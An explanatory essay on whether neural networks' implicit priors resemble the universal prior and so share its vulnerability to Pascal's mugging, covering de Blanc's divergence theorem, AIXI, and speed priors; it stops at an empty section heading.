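# Do neural networks' implicit priors resemble the universal prior behind Pascal's mugging?

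## Pascal's mugging and the condition that makes it work

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. A stranger promises or threatens something on an enormous scale, offers no evidence, and asks for a small sum of money. The agent thinks the stranger is lying, but if it multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, it can still conclude that it should pay, provided the stranger names a big enough number. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The mugging reaches a similar result with finite numbers.

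In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) posed the problem for an AI that runs a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, starts by giving every computable hypothesis some probability, with more for hypotheses that have short programs. Today's AI systems are instead neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody writes a list of starting probabilities into them, but they tend towards simple functions, and a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, including the mugger's. These similarities raise the question of whether neural networks share the property that makes Solomonoff's reasoner vulnerable to the mugging.

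Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff's universal prior. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, treat a trained model plus a compressed copy of a text as a program that outputs the text. Better training shortens the compressed copy and therefore the program, so they conclude that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, dispute this. They had 26 language models predict the next digit in sequences from a fixed class of programs, and the models put probability on continuations that no program in the class produces. They also point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes a surrogate prior already close to Solomonoff's, which is much of what the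 argument needed to show.

Pascal's mugging raises a narrower question than this dispute, namely how probable a prior makes claims that are short to describe but have enormous stakes. A network could match Solomonoff's method well on ordinary text and still depart from it completely on these claims.

### Credence, expected utility and complexity

A credence is the probability a reasoner gives to a claim. A prior is the set of credences the reasoner holds before seeing some evidence, which then shifts credence towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. An act's expected utility is the average utility (value) of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act that has a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives and otherwise achieves nothing has an expected utility of five lives. Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

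Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a K of about a million, because no program does much better than listing the flips. Changing the universal computer shifts K by at most a constant, and no algorithm can compute K for every string.

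Solomonoff's prior, the universal prior, weights each hypothesis by about 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* with a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify. It starts at about one in a million, and to reach even odds it needs evidence 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that strong can be easy to get, since a written record of twenty coin flips supplies it for the sequence that came up. But the penalty still seems large enough to dismiss a wild story from a stranger in the street.

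### Five dollars, ten livres

Numbers can grow far faster than the length of their descriptions. Yudkowsky's example uses up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high in which each three is the exponent of the one below. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, so 3^^^^3 is the number reached by starting from 3 and building a tower of threes as high as the previous result, about 3^^^3 times. A very short program can compute any of these numbers.

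In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world of the film) to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this hypothesis is more complex than the English sentence suggests. It requires that our world is a simulation, that the computer outside it has room for machines of any finite size, and that the stranger is in contact with whoever operates it. The credence should therefore be minute, but not nearly small enough to offset 3^^^^3. If it were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give 3^^^^3 for all practical purposes.

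In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the problem as a dialogue, with a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times its contents at perhaps one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the offer to two thousand times, Pascal lowers his credence because he doubts the man has 20,000 livres, so the offer is still not worth accepting.

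The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. He claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of it, and he asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the 10 livres in the wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected return is 100 happy days for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

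If Pascal made a mistake, it was to fix his credence in the promise before he heard how large the reward was. The philosopher Peter Baumann made a similar reply, that credence should fall as the promise grows. A 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, objects that the same magic would supply a small reward or a huge one, so the credence attaches to the magic and need not fall as the reward grows. One commenter answered that "he will keep any promise" covers promises that deserve very different credences, high for a card trick and very low for quadrillions of days. I find no decisive winner, but none is needed here, because both sides agree that what matters is how credence changes as the promise grows.

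### How fast credence has to fall

Bostrom's figures are too small to show the full problem. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a stranger having such powers, which makes a promise of 10^18 days worth less than one expected day. A reasoner who penalises complexity can also dismiss a promise of a googol (10^100) lives. Offsetting it takes a penalty of about 332 bits, and a full description of the higher universe, its laws and the mugger's motives could well be longer than that. A googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) is too large to dismiss this way. The hypothesis would need a complexity on the order of a googol bits, and a story told in two sentences cannot plausibly be that complex.

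The commenter who raised the card trick also proposed a general test, which uses a family of claims that differ only in one number, N. A reasoner is vulnerable to the mugging if credence multiplied by utility grows without bound as N increases.

To make the test exact, suppose that utility is proportional to N, the number of lives, and that credence is proportional to N^(−α), where α is the rate of decline. The expected value of the offer is then proportional to N × N^(−α) = N^(1−α). If α is below 1, the expected value grows without limit as N rises, so the mugger can always win by naming a larger number. If α is above 1, a larger number lowers the expected value, and if α is exactly 1, the number makes no difference. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry summarises the economist Robin Hanson's proposed penalty on claims to affect vast numbers of people. This penalty puts a reasoner at about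 α = 1, where the mugger gains nothing by raising the number, as the EA Forum's topic page points out.

A different threshold applies to a reasoner who considers every possible payoff at once. The total is then the sum of N^(1−α) over all positive whole numbers N, which is finite only when α is above 2. At α = 2 the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink towards zero but still add up to infinity.

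Suppose the credence is one in a million when N is 1, and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. The entries below are the expected number of lives saved by paying.

| α | N = 1,000 | N = one billion | N = 3^^^3 | Sum over all N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3^^^3 divided by a million | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | too large to write out | infinite |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | infinite |
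| 1.5 | 3 × 10^−8 | 3 × 10^−11 | practically zero | infinite |
| 2.5 | 3 × 10^−11 | 3 × 10^−20 | practically zero | about 0.0000026 |

If α is 0.5, a promise of a thousand lives is not worth five dollars, but any promise of more than a million is. If α is 1 or more, no number of promised lives makes the offer worth taking.

A prior based on K can give some enormous payoffs far more credence than 1/N, even though credences in mutually exclusive payoffs (exactly 1, exactly 2 and so on) cannot add up to more than 1. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, another LessWrong post, infers from this limit that credence has to fall faster than 1/N, which would leave 3^^^3 with less than one chance in 3^^^3. The inference is sound if credence never rises as N grows, but a prior based on K goes up and down. Most thousand-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits, whereas 3^^^3 can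 be described in a few symbols and so gets far more weight than they do. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds at most a few bits to the program but makes the payoff vastly larger, so α is practically zero along that sequence.

The credences that follow different offers also don't have to add up to 1, because the mugger names a different number in each offer, so each credence is based on different evidence.

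### A dominated choice and an undefined sum

The two thresholds separate two problems that people often confuse. The first is that a single offer can dominate a choice. The reasoner can calculate the expected value of each act, and paying comes out highest, which is why Pascal hands over his wallet in Bostrom's story.

The other problem is that expected utility may be undefined for every act. Hypotheses with gigantic payoffs exist whether or not a mugger mentions them, and some attach to keeping the five dollars or to crossing the road. If the positive contributions to an act's expected utility add up to plus infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, the total depends on the order of addition, and no act ranks above another. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this happens with any unbounded computable utility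 function under priors like Solomonoff's. Yudkowsky came to regard this as the worse problem. He also explained why it doesn't arise in prediction. The probability a hypothesis gives an observation, unlike a utility, can't exceed 1, so the contributions of complex hypotheses shrink with their weights.

If a reasoner's α is 1.5, no mugger can profit by inflating an offer to it, but the sum of its payoffs weighted by probability is still infinite. Training an AI to turn muggers away would therefore not show that its expected utilities exist.

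In the single-offer case, the choice depends on the difference paying makes, so the quantity to multiply by N is the credence that the people die if the agent refuses, minus the credence that they die if it pays. Several of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought this solved the problem because the possibilities should cancel. The stranger might kill everyone because he got the money, and even typing a random string of letters might set off a catastrophe outside the simulation. One reply was that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. The rejoinder was that this can't be presumed of a man who opens with an outrageous story that he stands to profit from.

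Both considerations affect whether the difference favours paying or refusing, but neither makes it zero, and with finite payoffs it would have to be almost exactly zero to be negligible. Suppose the agent's credence in the deaths is 10^−20 if it refuses and one part in a billion lower if it pays. The difference is 10^−29, which is negligible when a billion lives are at stake but decisive when 3^^^3 are. The five dollars would matter only if the two credences agreed to within roughly one part in 3^^^3. Rival gods can cancel out in Pascal's original wager because their infinite rewards are equally large, but, as the 2015 LessWrong post *Against Expected Utility* also argues, finite cases carry no such guarantee. The difference might instead favour refusing, in which case the agent would keep its money for an equally flimsy reason.

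Strictly, α should describe how this difference declines with N. A credence that falls slowly is a warning sign, but it can lead to a mugging only if the agent has some such difference, cares about lives without limit, and acts on the product of the difference and the value of the lives.

### Three things to call a network's prior

The definition of Solomonoff's reasoner includes its prior, so it is clear where to look for α. In a neural network, there are at least three possible places to look.

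One of a neural network's implicit priors is its prior over functions, which is the probability that the network expresses a given function when its parameters are drawn at random, before any training. Randomly initialized networks tend to express functions with short descriptions, and this simplicity bias invites the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity. The mugging depends on how much probability this prior assigns to functions with gigantic outputs.

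Training produces another candidate, the learned mixture. A sequence predictor perfectly trained on data from many sources predicts with a weighted average of those sources, and the weights reflect how often each source supplied the data. Here α depends on the training data, and a source with a short description gets extra weight only if such sources were common in that data.

The last candidate is a language model's credence in claims. It is the closest to the probability Pascal must assign to the mugger's threat, but also the hardest to define. A model may assign the threat a fairly high probability as the next piece of text, because people have been writing about Pascal's mugging since 2007, yet answer "practically zero" when a user asks how likely the threat is to be true. These two probabilities may fall at different rates as N grows.

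## The universal prior and why expected utility diverges under it

The universal prior describes what a computer would print if it ran random programs. Take a universal computer U and toss a fair coin each time it asks for the next bit of its program. The universal prior of an object x is the probability that the computer prints x and then halts. A particular program p, with a length of |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the prior is the sum

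m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), taken over every program p for which U(p) = x.

The string of bits x can stand for a number, a text or a full account of how the world works. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) presents the formula as combining two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and the formula gives no string a probability of zero because every string has at least one program that produces it. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, and the formula halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

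U has to recognise the end of a program without an end marker, so no valid program can be the beginning of a longer one. The probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 1. If the single bit 0 is a program, for example, it accounts for half of all coin sequences, and every other program has to start with 1. The total is below 1 because some coin sequences make U run forever.

The shortest program for x has K(x) bits and contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). A mugger relies on this lower bound. If some program of K bits produces what he describes, the reasoner starts with a credence of at least 2^(−K), however absurd the description. By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, m(x) is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that a string with many programs must also have a short one, so a string can't get a large probability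 from long programs alone.

### Typical numbers and compressible ones

A program can print a number N by listing its binary digits, which takes about log N bits (logarithms are base 2), plus a little more to mark where they end. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives log N + 2 log log N, plus a constant, as an upper bound on K(N). The credence in N is therefore at least about 1/(N × (log N)²).

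Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits, because there are too few short programs. At least 99.9% of the numbers up to any given limit have no description more than 11 bits shorter than the base-2 logarithm of that limit. A typical N therefore gets a credence of about 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, a typical 30-digit number gets a credence between 1 in 10^30 and 1 in 10^34. The logarithmic factors can't be dropped, because the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite.

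The universal prior might give an exceptional number such as 3^^^3 a probability of 2 to the power of minus a few hundred, while it gives a typical number of the same size a probability of about 1/3^^^3.

There is no computable limit to how far such exceptions can go. Suppose an algorithm could certify larger and larger lower bounds on K. A short program could use it to find and print the first number certified to have complexity above a million bits. But that program would itself describe the number in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. *Lecture notes* compares this proof to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words" seems to define that number in about a dozen words.

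The universal prior's credence in a payoff of N *or more* therefore falls very slowly. For any computable function that shrinks to zero, even 1/log log N, the credence is above that function for infinitely many N, so no rate of decline α greater than zero describes it.

Even the 1/N penalty on typical numbers gives less protection than it seems to. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out a conditional form of the coding theorem, in which the probability of x given side information y is 2^(−K(x|y)) up to a constant factor, where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. Once a mugger has read out a thousand random digits, a program for "he delivers the number he named" can copy them from his speech. The hypothesis that he is lying also has to account for those digits, so they lower the probability of both hypotheses equally, and the penalty only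 protects against payoffs that nobody has mentioned.

### A claim of 400 bits

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a mugger's whole story, including the number of lives, is 400 bits long. The credence is then 2^(−400), or about 4 in 10^121. If five dollars is again worth a thousandth of a life, the offer becomes worth taking at about 3 × 10^117 lives.

A typical number of that size would take about 390 of the 400 bits, leaving ten to describe the magic powers, the simulation and the mugger's motives. 3^^^3 is vastly larger but takes far fewer bits to describe. If switching to 3^^^^3 takes ten more bits, the credence only falls to about 4 in 10^124.

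A complete hypothesis also has to predict everything the reasoner has already seen. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, a short online note, describes a program that does this by listing all past observations in full. The program then computes n^^^n for some n and simulates that many long, happy lives. The list takes a huge number of bits, C, but C is the same for every n, and specifying n takes only about log n more. The credence in this hypothesis is therefore about 2^(−C)/n, and it contributes about 2^(−C) × (n^^^n)/n lives to expected utility.

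For n = 1, 2 and 3, the values of (n^^^n)/n are 1, 2 and a third of 3^^^3. If C is a quadrillion bits, the first two contributions are negligible, but the third is still enormous. The program also has to mark where n ends, which lowers the credence by roughly another factor of (log n)², but the contributions still grow without limit, so their sum is infinite.

The example assumes that utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, and that the universe is a program with a scratch area, so that computing n^^^n doesn't itself create anything of value. According to the note, the second assumption is odd metaphysics but could probably be dropped.

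### De Blanc's proof

De Blanc's 2007 theorem is about an agent facing a black box, and it doesn't involve happy lives or up-arrows. The agent types in a whole number, representing an action, and the box returns a whole number, representing an observation. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k.

A hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs. The agent gives some credence to every computable function that matches the results so far, and its utility U depends on the output. The expected utility of typing the input k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f, where p(f) is the agent's credence in f.

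All possible programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs from 0 to x produces on input k, leaving out those that never halt. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which measure how much a halting machine of a given size can do.

For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. If B exceeded f only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program s ignores its input, computes F(s) and prints the result. But B(s) is the largest output among programs 0 to s, which include program s, so B(s) is at least F(s). This contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

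The proof next converts large numbers into large utilities. For each program n, it constructs a hypothesis G(n). On inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) returns the recorded outputs. On any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for the first output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the result. The search always succeeds if utility is unbounded. So whenever program n halts on k, G(n) is a proper hypothesis that fits all the data, and it implies that typing k will produce a utility at least as large in absolute value as program n's output. A computer could turn program n into G(n) without determining whether program n halts.

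Suppose that some computable function gives a positive lower bound on the agent's credence in each hypothesis. Let q(x) be the reciprocal of the smallest of these bounds among the hypotheses G(0) to G(x), rounded up. Then q is computable, so B(x) is greater than q(x) for infinitely many x. Take one such x, and let n be the program that produced B(x). The hypothesis G(n) has a utility of at least B(x) in absolute value and a credence of at least 1/q(x), so the absolute value of its term in the sum is at least B(x)/q(x), which is more than 1.

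Because B grows without limit, this procedure picks out infinitely many different hypotheses. An infinite sum converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, but infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum diverges. The same holds for every input the agent hasn't tried, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose among them.

### Testing the premises

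The proof needs three things to be true:

- The agent gives every computable hypothesis that fits the data a credence above zero.
- A computable function sets a positive lower bound on each of these credences.
- Utility is unbounded, and some computable function that is also unbounded never exceeds it in absolute value.

The theorem depends on the requirement to include every computable hypothesis, as a failed counterexample shows. In 2011 the LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* proposed a list of hypotheses in which number i has a credence of 3/4^i and a payoff of at most 2^i. Each contributes at most 3/2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3, even though payoffs have no upper limit. The arithmetic is right, but commenters pointed out that the list leaves out most of the hypotheses the theorem requires. For example, it omits functions that match a listed one on every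 input tried so far but differ on later inputs. Another commenter observed that leaving these out means giving zero credence to possibilities such as the laws of physics failing on one particular day.

No computer can fully satisfy this requirement when the hypotheses are about endless sequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. Given any computable prior over endless sequences of bits, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable, but the prior gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so the whole sequence gets a probability of zero. The universal prior avoids this problem only because it is not computable. Every neural network that acts as a prior over such sequences has the problem, including one trained to imitate the universal prior.

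De Blanc's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to anything that runs on a computer, but expected utility can still diverge under a computable prior. A computable prior with an α of 2, for instance, has an infinite expected payoff.

The universal prior is uncomputable, but it has a computable lower bound. Program number n has a complexity of at most about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, so 2 to the power of minus that length is an easily calculated lower bound. One commenter on the 2011 post thought that people oversell the theorem because this premise is so strange, since it requires a number for every program, even when nobody can tell whether the program ever produces a hypothesis. The requirement is strange, and a reasoner could reasonably reject it, but anyone who adopts the universal prior has already accepted it.

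Another commenter suggested making credence proportional to 2^(−n) divided by the utility at stake. Every contribution would then be at most about 2^(−n), and the sum would converge. The theorem doesn't apply to this prior because the lower bound must be computable for every program, and the utility calculation for some programs never finishes. It doesn't apply to a prior that gives less weight to programs with longer running times for a similar reason.

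An agent can have unbounded utility even in a finite universe, though the 2011 post expresses doubt about this. A utility function covers every outcome the agent considers possible, and an agent that gives some credence to every computable hypothesis can't rule out larger universes. If it values each additional life equally, its utility is unbounded.

### Where simplicity comes in

The proof of divergence in de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, does not rely on a preference for simple hypotheses. De Blanc's example of a prior that meets the requirements guarantees program number i a weight of 2^(−i). If the programs are ordered by length, a 400-bit program is at around position 2^400, so its guaranteed weight has about 8 × 10^119 zeros after the decimal point, compared with about 120 under the universal prior. Expected utility still diverges under this much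 harsher penalty on complexity.

Expected utility also diverges for a reasoner who dislikes simplicity, such as one who gives all the programs shorter than a million bits a combined one billionth of the total credence and longer programs the rest. As long as the credence in each program has a computable lower bound, B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often.

A reasoner can have a strong simplicity bias and still have well-defined expected utilities. For example, its prior could weight each program by 2^(−length) but ignore programs longer than 1,000 bits. This prior has finitely many hypotheses, so every expected utility is finite. A single offer could still dominate the reasoner's choices, because 1,000 bits are probably enough to encode a story that includes 3^^^3. A 50-bit limit might exclude the story.

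A simplicity bias therefore makes a reasoner vulnerable only if a lower bound on credence also keeps credence from falling as fast as the payoff can rise. Experiments showing that a neural network prefers simple functions don't show whether it has such a bound for hypotheses with enormous payoffs.

### Ways out

De Blanc's 2009 paper extends the theorem to an agent that repeatedly acts and perceives, and whose utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If that utility is unbounded above, in a way that a computer can verify from finite stretches of the sequence, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or positive infinity. If the utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

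Gathering more evidence doesn't stop the divergence. The environments in the proof assign probability 1 to everything the agent has perceived so far, so Bayes' rule never lowers the agent's credence in them.

De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could give up, and considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest fix. Expected utility then always converges, but this doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. With a limit of 10^15 lives, the 400-bit claim is worth at most 4 × 10^(−106) lives, and the agent can ignore it. With a limit of 10^200 lives, the same claim can be worth 4 × 10^79 lives. A bound stops the mugger only if it is low compared with the reciprocal of the probabilities he can get the agent to assign to his claims.

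The agent could instead consider fewer hypotheses, since perhaps some computable environments deserve no credence. A crude way to do this is to exclude every hypothesis longer than 1,000 bits. It is hard to find a boundary that excludes the mugger's story for a reason other than its inconvenience.

A stranger option is an uncomputable utility function, such as the paper's example of an agent whose utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions. This utility has no upper limit, but no program can search for high values of it, as the proof requires. The paper concludes that the expected utility of any policy is finite. That is correct for the prior that gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i), because the program's complexity is at most about 2 log i, so the products of weight and complexity shrink quickly.

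Under the universal prior, expected utility diverges if an environment's utility equals its complexity, even though this utility function is uncomputable. Consider environments that show the agent a string of L bits followed by zeros forever. Together they have a credence of at least about 1/(L × (log L)²), and a typical one has a complexity of about L or more. They therefore contribute at least about 1/(log L)² to expected utility, and the sum over all L is infinite. For expected utility to be finite, an uncomputable utility function still has to grow slowly enough for the prior it is paired with.

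The last option is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions. De Blanc regards the assumption that it depends only on perceptions as perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it resembles supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The original mugging doesn't fit this assumption, because the people under threat live outside the Matrix and the agent may never perceive what happens to them, so the 2009 theorem doesn't strictly apply. But if the agent counts lives wherever they are, the sum with n^^^n happy lives still diverges, whether or not the agent ever observes any of them.

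### When a universal agent has expected utilities

The best-known agent built on the universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward across all computable environments. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the standard version, because each reward lies within fixed limits and later rewards count for less, so the total is bounded.

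Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. This means they have to account for programs in the universal prior that stop producing output partway through, which make the probabilities of the possible next perceptions add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next.

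Under the second reading, they calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which in effect assigns the missing probability to whatever continuation is worst for the agent. The result is finite if utility is bounded. If utility is never negative but has no upper limit, the integral exists but may be infinite. This pessimism does not prevent the mugging, because the environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing output and so have no missing probability to reassign.

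Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Any such utility function is bounded in their setting, because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. This makes the space of histories compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded. The theorem therefore doesn't affect de Blanc's result about unbounded utilities.

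A bounded utility function is enough to guarantee that expected utilities exist, but not that one policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time step t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, and never pressing earns nothing. Every policy has a definite value, but none is best, because any policy that presses the button can be improved by waiting one more step.

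### The choice of universal computer

All of these credences depend on the universal computer U. Switching from one machine to another can change K by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that makes one simulate the other. This constant hardly matters in many applications, but it can be decisive for a single claim.

One universal machine prints the mugger's hypothesis if the first bit of its program is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on U. It gives that hypothesis a credence of at least one half and lengthens the programs for every other hypothesis by only one bit. A different machine might print the mugger's hypothesis only if the program carries 1,000 bits of padding. The 400-bit claim would then need 1,400 bits, and its credence would fall from about 4 in 10^121 to about 4 in 10^422.

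Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly the choice of universal prior can affect AIXI. They take an arbitrary computable policy and construct a universal prior that gives most of its weight to an environment where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small future reward, such as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it never tests the threat of zero reward, it never learns that the threat is empty. With a threshold of 0.001, the universal machine that defines this prior needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

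This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that the threat controls the agent's behavior because the agent assigns it a high probability. Rewards are already bounded, so the threatened loss can't be astronomically large, and a bounded utility function offers no protection.

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes everything the agent perceives during a finite lifetime independent of its actions, so all policies are equally good. Paying a mugger would then be exactly as good as refusing him. But the universal machine that defines this prior has no programs shorter than the number of steps in the agent's lifetime. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, though they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but he found that the probability distribution he was looking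 for does not exist.

The choice of machine can thus determine how much credence a particular mugger gets, and even whether the balance favours paying him or refusing, but it can't make expected utility converge. If a new machine adds at most 1,000 bits to every program, the lower bound on credences shrinks by a factor of at most 2^1000. The new bound is still a positive computable function, and B exceeds its reciprocal infinitely often.

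## Priors that fall with the size of the payoff or the cost of computing it

Changing what the prior penalises can make expected utility converge, though changing the universal computer can't. The universal prior depends only on program length, so a short program that runs for 3^^^3 steps gets the same weight as an equally short one that stops after ten. Some alternatives also penalise running time, and others penalise large payoffs. The implicit prior of a neural network that favours simple functions might be closer to one of these than to the universal prior.

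### Penalising running time

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" over possible universes. He imagines a programmer with limited computing resources, who is therefore less likely to reach universes that take more steps to compute. He postulates that all the universes that take more than t steps to compute, by the most efficient general method, have a combined prior probability of about 1/t.

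Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a more direct version of the speed prior, in which a program of l bits that produces its output in t steps contributes 2^(−l)/t to the probability of that output. They also show that the contribution under Schmidhuber's original is 2^(−2l)/t, up to a constant factor, so the original penalises length more heavily. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps contributes about one in a billion under the newer version and about one in 10^15 under the original.

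In a simplified case, this penalty is enough to keep expected utility finite. Suppose that each hypothesis is a program with a credence of 2^(−l)/t, where t counts every step it ever runs. Suppose also that its utility is at most c × t for some constant c. If simulating a life takes at least a million steps, for example, t steps can contain at most t/1,000,000 lives. The hypothesis then contributes at most

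2^(−l)/t × c × t = c × 2^(−l)

to expected utility. The running time cancels, however large it is. The weights 2^(−l) add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so the whole sum is at most c.

Evidence raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Observations eliminate most programs and scale up the credence in the rest, so the limit becomes c divided by the prior probability of the observations. That could be very large, but a particular mugger's offer has a tighter limit. Suppose his story takes 400 more bits to specify than the ordinary explanation of everything seen so far, the ordinary explanation takes 10^100 steps to compute, and a life takes at least 10^20. If he promises N lives, his story needs at least N × 10^20 steps, so its credence is at most 2^(−400) × 10^100/(N × 10^20). Multiplying by N gives an expected payoff of at most about 4 × 10^(−41) lives, whatever number he names.

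The argument fails if utility depends on a number that a program can write down without counting up to it. For example, an agent might value the balance shown on a bank statement, and a 50-bit program might print "3^^^3" there in 1,000 steps. A speed prior gives this program a credence of about 10^(−18), which is not nearly small enough to offset 3^^^3. A family of such programs, one for each n^^^n, makes the expected utility infinite again, even though de Blanc's theorem doesn't cover speed priors.

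Requiring the program to write out every digit doesn't help either. A googolplex has about a googol digits, so a 100-bit program that prints them all has a credence of roughly 10^(−130). Multiplying a googolplex by that credence still gives, for all practical purposes, a googolplex.

### The painted backdrop

When Yudkowsky first posed the problem, he considered penalizing hypotheses for the time and memory they take to compute. In *Pascal's Mugging* he calls this penalty a hack that works, and asks whether explanations that need more computation are really less likely to be true. Drawing tiny lights on a backdrop takes far less computation than running real galaxies, so a reasoner with this prior might conclude that the galaxies are just lights on a backdrop. It might also conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind.

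How badly this distorts belief depends on how many more steps it takes to compute real galaxies than a convincing backdrop. If real galaxies took 10^90 times as many, the penalty would be about 299 bits. The backdrop would be more probable only if its program was less than 299 bits longer, and that program would have to reproduce every telescope image ever taken. A program that calculated galaxies only when somebody looked at them might meet both conditions.

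Quantum physics is a harder case, because the known general methods for simulating n interacting particles on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The penalty in bits is then roughly proportional to n. For the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, no feasible experiment could provide enough evidence to overcome the penalty.

Schmidhuber accepts consequences of this kind as predictions. Under his prior, apparently random events such as the decay of a neutron must follow a pattern that a short, fast program could generate, and he suggests that nobody has found one because nobody has looked systematically. The prior also gives a probability of at most 2^(−n) to our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, unless its early history took an unusual amount of computation. For example, a future a thousand times longer than the past has a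 probability of at most about one in a thousand.

A reasoner with a speed prior can still predict well. Filan and colleagues consider sequences that some program generates in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. On these sequences, the number of errors under either version of the speed prior grows only with the logarithm of the length. Success on data that are easy to compute therefore doesn't show whether a predictor penalises running time.

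They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either version of the speed prior on every sequence. The proof adapts Putnam's construction. If such an algorithm existed, it could be used to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence on which the prior gets every bit wrong. But the prior should make few errors on a sequence that can be generated that quickly. A neural network that does limited computation for each prediction can behave like a speed prior on some data but not on all.

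### Penalising leverage

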